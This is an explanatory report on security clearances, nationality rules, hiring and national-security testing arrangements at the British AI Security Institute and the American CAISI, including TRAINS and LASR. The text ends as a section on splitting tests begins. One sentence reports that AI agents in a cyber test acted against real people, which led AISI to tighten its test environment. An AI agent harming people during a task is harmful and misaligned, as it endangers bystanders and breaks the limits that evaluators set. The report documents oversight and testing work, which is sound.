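# Security clearances, nationality rules and national-security work in government AI institutes

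## How security vetting and citizenship rules work in British and American government

Britain and the United States each run a government institute that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. The British institute, AISI, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers measure what new models can do, focusing mainly on dangers to national security and public safety, and work on safeguards. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff.

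The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* gives no headcount but describes a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. Its small teams work on cyber attack, chemistry and biology, AI agent security, and evaluating American and foreign models.

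In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's *Careers* page still places it in the old department, but by September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The July reorganisation also put the government's vetting service under a new Cabinet Office agency, so AISI and the people who vet its staff now answer to the same department.

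### Four rules that people often confuse

Citizenship rules determine whether a government may employ someone at all, or in a particular post. Suitability checks examine an applicant's character and record to establish whether they are who they claim to be, have a serious criminal conviction, or lied on the application. A clearance is a formal decision that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. The narrowest test is "need to know", under which whoever holds a piece of classified material judges whether a particular colleague requires it to do their job.

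These rules apply separately, so a person can satisfy one and fail another. A French engineer might pass a suitability check and work on AI models in London for years without a clearance. An American with a Top Secret clearance who tests models for hacking skills has no right to see the results of a colleague's classified biology test. Some documents also carry a nationality marking, "UK EYES ONLY" in Britain or "NOFORN" (no foreign nationals) in the United States, which bars foreign colleagues from seeing them regardless of their clearance.

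### British vetting, level by level

British classified material comes in three grades: OFFICIAL, which covers most government work, then SECRET and TOP SECRET. Vetting levels loosely follow these grades. The table below combines the government's guidance *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024, with the residence periods that the AI Security Institute gives its applicants.

| Level | What it permits | What vetting staff examine | Usual UK residence | Formal review |
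|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No period stated | None stated |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts close to public figures at risk; material useful to terrorists; unescorted entry to certain sites | BPSS, a security questionnaire, employer's records, spent and unspent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | 2 years or more | After 10 years |
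| Security Check (SC) | Long-term, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | All the CTC checks, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more | After 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material | All the SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a long interview, and interviews with referees | 10 years or more | After 7 years |

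Some contractors face earlier reviews. There are also enhanced versions of SC and DV, for a small set of posts.

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is a pre-employment check and confers no clearance. Employers carry it out on everyone with access to government assets, including contractors and temporary staff. For a typical technical post, the AI Security Institute requires BPSS and strongly prefers people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), as in its *Expression of Interest* for AI researchers. Security Check (SC) is the lowest clearance that allows regular access to secrets. A department can also require SC for a post that doesn't involve routinely handling SECRET papers, if the person in it will know enough to piece together a secret plan or project, or could not make reasonable career progress without the clearance.

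UK vetting usually requires a period of residence in the country because staff search British police, credit and security records, which contain little about somebody who arrived last year. A British citizen who has spent a decade in California can therefore have the same difficulty as a newly arrived foreigner.

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. The department responsible for the post decides which level it requires. A sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller, then opens the application and sends the candidate a questionnaire. In most cases United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting provider, makes the enquiries. Its guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, describes interviews of about three hours, mostly by video. The interviewer asks about family and other relationships, foreign travel, money,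 past drug use, hobbies and general political views, and looks for anything that could expose the person to bribery or blackmail. UKSV tells applicants that most embarrassing facts have little or no security significance, but that lying about them can mean being denied clearance.

The decision to grant a clearance may fall to UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the department that wants the clearance, or a security unit that serves several departments. The decision-maker considers how serious any troubling conduct was, how often it happened, why it happened, and whether it leaves the person open to pressure. Personal circumstances count against an applicant only if they leave the applicant open to pressure or make a security breach more likely.

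An employee or contractor can appeal an adverse vetting decision inside the organisation that made it, sometimes in two stages. They can then appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but must notify it of their intention within 28 days of the internal result. Applicants without a job offer have no right of appeal, and the law does not oblige a new employer to explain a refusal on security grounds. UK Security Vetting advises candidates not to resign from their present job until the sponsor confirms both the clearance and a start date, which matters to a researcher with a competing offer from a company.

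### British nationality rules and reserved posts

Britain's restriction on foreigners in the civil service rests on the Act of Settlement of 1700 and the Aliens Restriction (Amendment) Act of 1919, though later governments have made wide exceptions to it. Most posts today are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and to Europeans with settled status under the post-Brexit scheme. The AI Security Institute applies these rules to its non-technical staff but can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work.

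Ministers can also certify a foreigner for a civil service post under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955 if no suitably qualified British candidate is available, or if the foreigner has exceptional qualifications or experience. A leading machine learning researcher could plausibly meet that test.

Only UK nationals may hold reserved posts, because the government considers that the work requires special allegiance to the state. Posts in the intelligence services are reserved, and posts elsewhere can be if they involve intelligence from those services or other information whose disclosure would damage national security. Because reservation applies to the post and vetting to the person, an Australian who has lived in London for twelve years may have enough UK residence for Developed Vetting (DV) but still be ineligible for a reserved post that requires it.

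### American limits on employing non-citizens

In the United States the citizenship question comes earlier and excludes more people. Two separate rules apply to an ordinary federal job.

Executive Order 11935, which President Ford signed in September 1976, limits the competitive service to American citizens and nationals. The competitive service is the large group of federal jobs that agencies fill through open competition under civil service rules. Three months earlier, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban because the Civil Service Commission had imposed it without a clear mandate from the president or Congress. Ford's order provided that mandate, but it allows exceptions in specific cases where the efficiency of the service requires them. Agencies can also hire some people outside the competitive service.

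Those who enter that way are then subject to the second rule, which concerns pay. The annual appropriations law, through which Congress funds the government, has long barred the government from paying federal employees in the continental United States who are not citizens. It exempts permanent residents seeking citizenship, refugees and people granted asylum who have declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens, and people who owe allegiance to the United States. A researcher on an ordinary work visa fits none of these categories.

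Both rules apply only to employees, so they do not cover guest researchers, who work at an agency under an agreement and draw no federal salary. An agency may also set a stricter rule, as NIST does by requiring citizenship for all employment at CAISI.

### Public trust, Secret, Top Secret and TS/SCI

In the American government, different officials set policy on suitability and clearance. The director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, makes policy for posts that do not involve national security, while the Director of National Intelligence makes it for those that do. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, describes this division in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

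A public trust post is one whose holder could damage confidence in the government, but not national security, by abusing it. Holders typically run large payment systems or hold sensitive personal records. The agency rates the post as moderate or high risk, and investigators check the candidate's conduct, honesty, criminal record and drug use accordingly. A favourable result allows the person to do the job but gives no access to classified information, although applicants often call it a clearance.

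American security clearance levels depend on the harm that a leak could do. Executive Order 13526, which currently governs classification, defines Secret information as material whose unauthorised disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security. For Top Secret information, the standard is "exceptionally grave damage". A lower level, Confidential, matters little here. Sensitive Compartmented Information, the SCI in TS/SCI, is intelligence that agencies restrict by source or method. It is a set of compartments, not a level above Top Secret. A person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for SCI, signs a further secrecy agreement, and gets access to individual compartments as the work requires. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test.

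The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most American vetting investigations, and adjudicators then decide who is eligible. Until recently, agencies repeated the investigation every few years. DCSA ended these repeat investigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record searches flag new arrests, debts and similar events as they occur. Britain still relies mainly on reviews after seven or ten years, though the department that carries the risk can start one sooner.

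### The adjudicative guidelines

American adjudicators apply thirteen published guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Each guideline describes a concern, the facts that raise it and the facts that lessen it. Adjudicators must judge the "whole person", so a single bad fact seldom decides a case. Five of the guidelines come up most often in scientists' cases.

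- Foreign influence covers relatives, friends, colleagues and financial interests abroad. The question is whether they create a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty. The country matters a great deal, as does the closeness of the tie.
- Foreign preference covers conduct that puts another country's interests first. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an American unless it comes with a real conflict of interest or an attempt at concealment.
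- Outside activities covers work, paid or unpaid, for a foreign government, organisation or national. It also covers any body, American or foreign, that analyses or publishes on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology.
- Drug involvement covers illegal use and the misuse of prescription drugs. Time since the last use helps, and a separate statute forbids agencies to clear a current unlawful user.
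- Financial considerations covers unpaid debts, unexplained wealth and habits that could tempt someone to sell information.

Someone denied a security clearance by an American agency can expect more explanation than a British job applicant. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, they are entitled to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits. They can also request the documents behind the decision, have a lawyer at their own expense, and appeal to a panel of at least three people.

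The same order confines ordinary clearances to citizens, so a permanent resident who qualifies for federal employment under the pay rule can still be barred from classified work. As a narrow exception, an agency may grant limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise when its mission gives compelling reasons. The access covers a specific programme or project and may not exceed the level of information that the United States would release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life. On paper, a British or Canadian AI specialist could meet these conditions, but a Chinese or Iranian one could hardly do so, however long they had lived in America, because the limit on access depends on citizenship.

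### How long a clearance takes

Britain publishes very little about current waiting times. The latest numerical targets and results are in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). UKSV then aimed to finish 85% of routine CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, but it completed only 15% of CTC and SC cases on time in September 2022 and only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022. Departments could ask for priority on up to 3% of their requests, and UKSV came closer to its targets for those.

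Ministers have since said that UKSV's performance has recovered, but they have given no figures. In November 2025 an MP asked what proportion of CTC and SC checks had finished within 25 days in each of the previous six months. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that UKSV was meeting its agreed targets, but did not give the proportion (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). In April 2026 he repeated the assurance and added that releasing detailed performance data could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). UKSV regularly reviews its targets with departments, so the targets it is meeting may no longer be the old limits of 25 and 95 days.

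American figures are newer and more plentiful, but they measure different things. The table gives average times in days. American statistics now group Secret clearances under "moderate risk" and Top Secret clearances under "high risk".

| Measure | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, national security posts across the executive branch, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
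| Background investigation alone, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, defence contractors, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 | 243 |

The first two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council, whose targets for the whole process are 40 and 75 days. The contractor figures are DCSA's, as the trade news site ClearanceJobs reported them from a meeting of officials and industry. Much of the gap between the rows arises because agencies had reported only the fastest 90% of cases since 2004 and began counting every case in 2026. Contractors' Top Secret cases took 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

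The first row is the better guide to a typical hire at a federal institute, but it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. People with long foreign histories probably make up a good part of that tenth, since investigators have to verify each foreign residence, relative and employer. The published figures are also inconsistent. For the quarter from April to June 2026, the main progress report gives 67 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, while the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60. GAO, the congressional auditor, also cites a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not record or report their clearance times accurately. The figures are accurate enough to distinguish three months from eight, but not to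 show much smaller differences.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start work before their full investigation is finished, on a preliminary determination, which is a quick decision based on forms, fingerprints and a few productive record checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. A preliminary determination lets a new researcher begin unclassified work but does not in itself give access to classified files, so a team can employ someone for months who cannot join part of its work.

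### What weighs most on AI researchers

A typical AI researcher might take a first degree in one country, a doctorate in another and a job in a third, with co-authors in several more. Vetting systems developed around people with more settled lives, and they check each of these steps.

Years spent abroad are probably the largest obstacle in Britain, because the expectation of ten years' UK residence for Developed Vetting (DV) excludes most people who came for a doctorate or a first job. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* similarly argues that long and restrictive clearance procedures can prevent experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The two years expected for Security Check (SC) clearance are much easier to meet, and a foreign researcher who joins AISI on a visa could become eligible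 during a single contract.

The first obstacle to an American clearance is citizenship, and naturalisation removes that formal bar. Adjudicators are not concerned with foreign birth or a foreign accent, but they are concerned with family abroad. A naturalised citizen whose parents live in Toronto has a simple case, while one whose parents live in Beijing must persuade an adjudicator that nobody could use the parents as leverage, and may fail through no fault of their own. British interviewers also ask about family and foreign relationships, but UKSV publishes nothing as detailed as the American guidelines, so British applicants have less information about how such ties will count.

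A grant from an overseas government, a paid advisory role with a foreign company or shares in one can each fall under the American guidelines on foreign influence or outside activities. A joint paper with a foreign co-author is a weaker tie and doesn't disqualify an applicant by itself. But the SF-86, the long-standing American clearance form, asks about close or continuing contacts with foreign nationals over the previous seven years, including those who share "common interests" with the applicant, and a regular collaborator abroad can easily meet that description. The form also asks about foreign conferences and advice to foreign businesses. A machine learning researcher with forty co-authors has to decide which of them to list, find their details and wait while investigators follow them up. Leaving a name out to save time is worse, because British and American adjudicators treat concealment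 as evidence about honesty and may reject an application that the contact itself would not have harmed.

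## 2023 to autumn 2024: recruiting from AI companies and universities

Testing an advanced AI model requires people who have built or studied such models, and in early 2023 nearly all of them worked for companies, universities or small non-profit laboratories. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants that June. Only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). He had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

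Governments had secret knowledge about weapons and attacks that the companies lacked. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded AISI, argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". Someone checking whether a chatbot could help to make a chemical weapon needs to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that information. Both countries therefore had to recruit machine learning researchers from outside government to work with the security specialists they already employed.

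### The Taskforce and its advisory board

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised him the same freedom to make decisions quickly that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic. AI companies had agreed to give his team early or priority access to their models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Hogarth had been an early backer of the AI company Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the post.

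Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and announced the first seven members of its advisory board. Three held senior national-security posts:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency
- Matt Collins, Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security
- Alex van Someren, Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

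The others were Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal; Paul Christiano, who had run an OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and leader of the medical profession; and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was the prime minister's representative for the coming AI summit. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made twelve days later, listed the same seven members. The board continued to advise the Taskforce after it became AISI in November.

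Security concerns shaped the institute's work as well as the board. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that the government published a discussion paper on AI risks shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, and that it included previously classified information. DSIT's founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope and committed the institute to drawing on specialists from the defence and national security community. By February 2024 AISI had chosen chemical and biological weapons and cyber attack as the first forms of misuse to study.

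This early record shows that the institute was already paying attention to security before 2025. But the 2023 plan was also broad. The founding paper listed discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy among the first things to test for, and the Taskforce brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design social evaluations. The paper used "AI security" to mean only the protection of AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, and covered weapons and cybercrime separately under "dual-use capabilities". What happened to the social research is therefore a better measure of how sharply AISI later changed direction than the amount of security work it did.

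### Who joined, and from where

Hogarth said his hardest task was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Companies could offer them far more money, as well as prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. In its second progress report, published in October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) conceded that it could not match the companies' pay and would have to compete on its mission.

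The first recruits had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three American research organisations: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director and kept his university post. David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury from Humane Intelligence, a group that tests AI systems for social harms. Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as research directors in early 2024. Irving later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined because he thought technical safety research was moving too slowly, coordination between AI developers and society had too few resources, and governments had a large part to play in that coordination.

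Hogarth at first measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. He began giving headcounts in February 2024. The table combines his first three reports with the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 |
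| October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| January to February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |

Total experience can make a small team look stronger than it is, since one senior professor can add more years than several engineers. Headcount grew more steadily, and in February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. He also announced two departures that month. Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Chowdhury and AISI agreed to find other ways of working together.

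The progress reports name laboratories but give no breakdown by nationality. They describe a team drawn "from across the world". In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people in the United States. The clearest individual case is Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American and Harvard graduate who was leading the team that attacks models' safeguards when the New York Times visited in 2026.

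The Taskforce paired its researchers with a dedicated team of civil servants. Its director, Ollie Ilott, was also a civil servant and had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The Taskforce turned to outside organisations for skills that neither group had. It had 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. They included ARC Evals, which had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and the American research institute RAND.

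### Hiring without an open competition

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them, and the Civil Service Commission, which is independent, regulates their use. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the institute had to start quickly and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

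Exceptions were not unusual. Departments made 6,977 of their 98,328 appointments by exception in 2023/24, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2024). They can normally make such appointments for up to two years on their own authority, but they need the Commission's prior approval if the post's grade or salary reaches Pay Band 2, the second rung of the senior civil service. This rule was awkward for AISI because market pay could bring an engineer's salary up to that threshold even when the post was not senior.

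The regulator responded with a "class approval", which allows a department to get several exceptional appointments approved before it has identified the people, provided that the posts and the hiring process meet agreed conditions. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The regulator began with a small number of posts, expanded the pilot as its confidence grew, and later offered the arrangement to other organisations. Its account is favourable, as one might expect from the body that approved the scheme, and doesn't include how long AISI's hiring took in practice.

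A freedom of information reply, DSIT's *Response* (2024), lists 15 appointments by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024, five of them technical staff at AISI. Four of the five were senior executive officers, a middle-management grade, and the other was one grade higher. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people at AISI whose appointments by exception the department reported between April and October 2025. Their jobs ranged from research engineer to head of alignment and chief information security officer, and every appointment was for 24 months.

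A Security Check usually requires the applicant to have lived in the UK for about as long as these contracts last. Recruits who moved to Britain for the job could therefore start unclassified work immediately, but might wait most of their contract for regular access to secret material.

### The pay allowance

AISI narrowed the gap with company salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. In its summer 2024 advert *UX Engineer*, DSIT offered £85,000 to £115,000 for someone to design the software that testers use. At the bottom of that range, an allowance of £42,505 doubled the base salary of £42,495. DSIT calculated its pension contribution on the base salary alone. The advert listed the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)".

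The same structure was in use in 2026, when the highest standard level at the AI Security Institute (AISI) paid £145,000, of which £70,395 was allowance. The level below had the same base salary, so promotion raised only the allowance. This structure let AISI pay researchers more without giving them the rank of senior officials. Many had still turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to the New York Times.

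### Opening technical posts to foreigners

A section 12 exception waives the competition but not the nationality rules, so AISI must have another legal basis for taking people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. In its adverts, AISI encourages people to apply even if they fail the standard civil service nationality test, but does not explain how it would employ them. Possible routes include a ministerial certificate for an exceptionally qualified foreigner and a secondment, in which a university or company lends a member of staff. AISI used secondments from the beginning.

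### The US AI Safety Institute

The American government announced its own institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it in NIST, which mainly works on measurement science and technical standards. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

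Five more leaders followed in April. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives their backgrounds:

- Paul Christiano, from the British advisory board, became head of AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, after leaving OpenAI.
- Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, ran an AI division at the University of Southern California and had spent over a decade in government, including at the research agencies that serve the Pentagon and the intelligence services.
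- Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, became senior adviser and handled relations with civil society.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer, came from another agency of the Commerce Department.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, came from the White House science office.

Christiano was the only one of these five who had led technical work at an AI company. His job at the American institute was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern". So security was central to the institute's testing from the spring of 2024, and the administration also wanted it to work with civil society and foreign partners.

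The American institute had much less money than AISI, its British counterpart. DSIT had promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024/25 budget every year until the end of the decade, subject to continued need. By 2026 AISI had £360 million of government backing in total, while the American institute was due to receive about $10 million for that year, the New York Times reported.

Federal limits on hiring and paying non-citizens also gave the American institute fewer ways to employ foreigners. NIST could work around these limits through partners in universities, companies and non-profits, and through guest researchers, who could contribute to research but had to be paid by someone else. The institute was willing to borrow people, as it did with Reich, who was on leave from Stanford, but it is unclear how many guest researchers it used in 2024.

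### The agreement of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, work together on technical research and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

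The institutes made only a weak commitment on staff, to "explore personnel exchanges", with no numbers, dates or terms. The headlines of the US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, made the exchanges sound settled, but the text also mentions only exploring them. Neither document covers clearances or the citizenship of the staff who might move. Any exchange would still have been subject to British residence requirements and American citizenship rules. In May, AISI announced a similar partnership with Canada that also included routes for secondments.

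The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* described the partnership as modelled on the one between GCHQ and the American National Security Agency. Neither government made that comparison in its published account, and the comparison suggests a closer arrangement than the terms support. The institutes planned to share information across all their activities, but only as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. Contracts mattered because both institutes depended on companies for access to unreleased models. If a developer's contract with AISI restricted what it could pass on, the memorandum gave the Americans no right to see the results.

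## Late 2024: how testing was divided between cleared and uncleared staff

In October and November 2024, the American and British governments announced formal arrangements for their new AI researchers to work with officials who had secret knowledge of weapons and hacking.

### The American memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of advanced models between the US AI Safety Institute and the agencies that hold the relevant secrets. The institute was to lead voluntary unclassified testing before release and act as the government's main contact with AI developers. The agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields.

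| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | No lead agency; Energy Department to run a pilot project |
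| Models acting harmfully on their own | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

The Energy Department got all the nuclear work, including the unclassified part. American law puts information about nuclear weapons in its own category, Restricted Data, and the department issues separate clearances for it. An outside team would have had little useful material to test with.

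Testing for chemical and biological weapons risks was harder to assign. Biden gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to agree on a roadmap for classified tests that had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking a test for weapons development. The United States has renounced both kinds of weapon by treaty, so a simulation that looked like weapons design could cause diplomatic trouble.

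The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of hacking ability. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if developers cooperated. The NNSA also had 180 days to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model at a suitable classification level. Donald Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, before any of these deadlines. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of how the Biden administration meant to divide the work, but not of what the agencies later did.

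Any agency that tested a model had to give the institute its results within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If a model was found to be seriously dangerous, the institute would then tell the developer. The testing provisions set no clearance requirement for the institute's own staff, so an official without the right clearance could have passed on a warning without being able to examine the grounds for it.

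Biden also declared it a national-security priority to bring highly skilled foreign AI specialists to the United States. He told several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security but not Commerce, which houses the institute, to use faster clearance procedures to address their shortage of AI staff. Faster clearances would have done little for the foreign specialists anyway, because only citizens can get ordinary American clearances.

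### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which put part of the memorandum into practice. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute was the chair and the first members came from four departments:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office
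- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). Taskforce members agreed to contribute experts, equipment and other resources, to develop new tests together, and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to get a model to provide dangerous help. The taskforce covered nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

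TRAINS gave a small institute access to other agencies' cleared staff and secure buildings without hiring or building its own. This made the institute dependent on those agencies. The chair could convene the members, but each agency still decided who had a need to know its secrets. NIST's announcement gives no staff numbers or budget, so it is hard to judge how much testing the members did together in the first months.

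### Britain's laboratory and AISI's security partners

Five days after the TRAINS announcement, the British minister Pat McFadden launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference in London. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* listed ten partners. Six were public bodies: AISI, its parent department DSIT, the Foreign Office, GCHQ, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The others were the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company. The government initially contributed £8.22 million, according to the University of Oxford.

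LASR has a different job from AISI. Its partners study how attackers might use AI or attack AI systems, and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists turning research into commercial products as another aim. McFadden also wanted to work with allied countries, starting with the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and NATO members.

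AISI's part in LASR is unclear. The university's list of partners omits AISI and Dstl, and the launch notice from LASR (2024) mentions only the "UK Government" alongside the universities, the Turing and Plexal. AISI was probably a collaborator rather than one of the institutions doing most of LASR's research.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, AISI staff work with the NCSC and LASR to identify ways AI could make serious cyber attacks easier, then define the skills a model would need and build tests for them. They had built more than 80 automated cyber tests when the agenda was published. They do similar work on ordinary crime with the Home Office, police and national-security officials. The agenda also lists Dstl as a partner but doesn't describe any joint project. It gives no details of AISI's work on chemistry and biology, listed as "dual-use science", because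 the subject is sensitive.

The British arrangement looks looser than the American one, in which a presidential document sets out which body runs which test. AISI can share a problem with the NCSC and use its experts without such a document. But outsiders have no British equivalent to check each body's actions against.

### Which arrangements survive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. Biden had kept that subject separate from the institute's testing of models for public release. Trump told the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods, some of them possibly classified, within 120 days, and promised a classified annex. He gave no task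 to the Commerce Department or to NIST's institute, by then called CAISI. Three days earlier, he had ordered a classified process for testing models' cyber skills, with NIST only in a consulting role (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The institute therefore lost the presidential instruction that had made it the lead for unclassified testing, but it kept its agreements with developers. In May 2026 NIST (2026) announced new agreements that allow testing in classified environments, and said that evaluators from across government could take part and give regular feedback through TRAINS. The taskforce then had members from more than ten agencies. Both statements predate the cancellation by about a month, so they are better evidence that TRAINS survived the 2025 change of president than that it survived the 2026 change of policy.

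The British links have lasted. LASR opened a call for research on AI supply chains in March 2026, with a July deadline. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published work with the NCSC on how the methods security researchers use to report software flaws could be adapted for flaws in AI safeguards. A year later, the NCSC helped AISI tighten its testing after AI agents in a cyber test acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

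### How a sensitive test can be split

Neither government has published a full procedure for dividing a test between cleared and uncleared staff, but the order of work is fairly easy to reconstruct from the American memorandum, a NIST job advert and AISI's descriptions of its own methods. The errors at each stage are mostly inferred from what uncleared staff cannot see.

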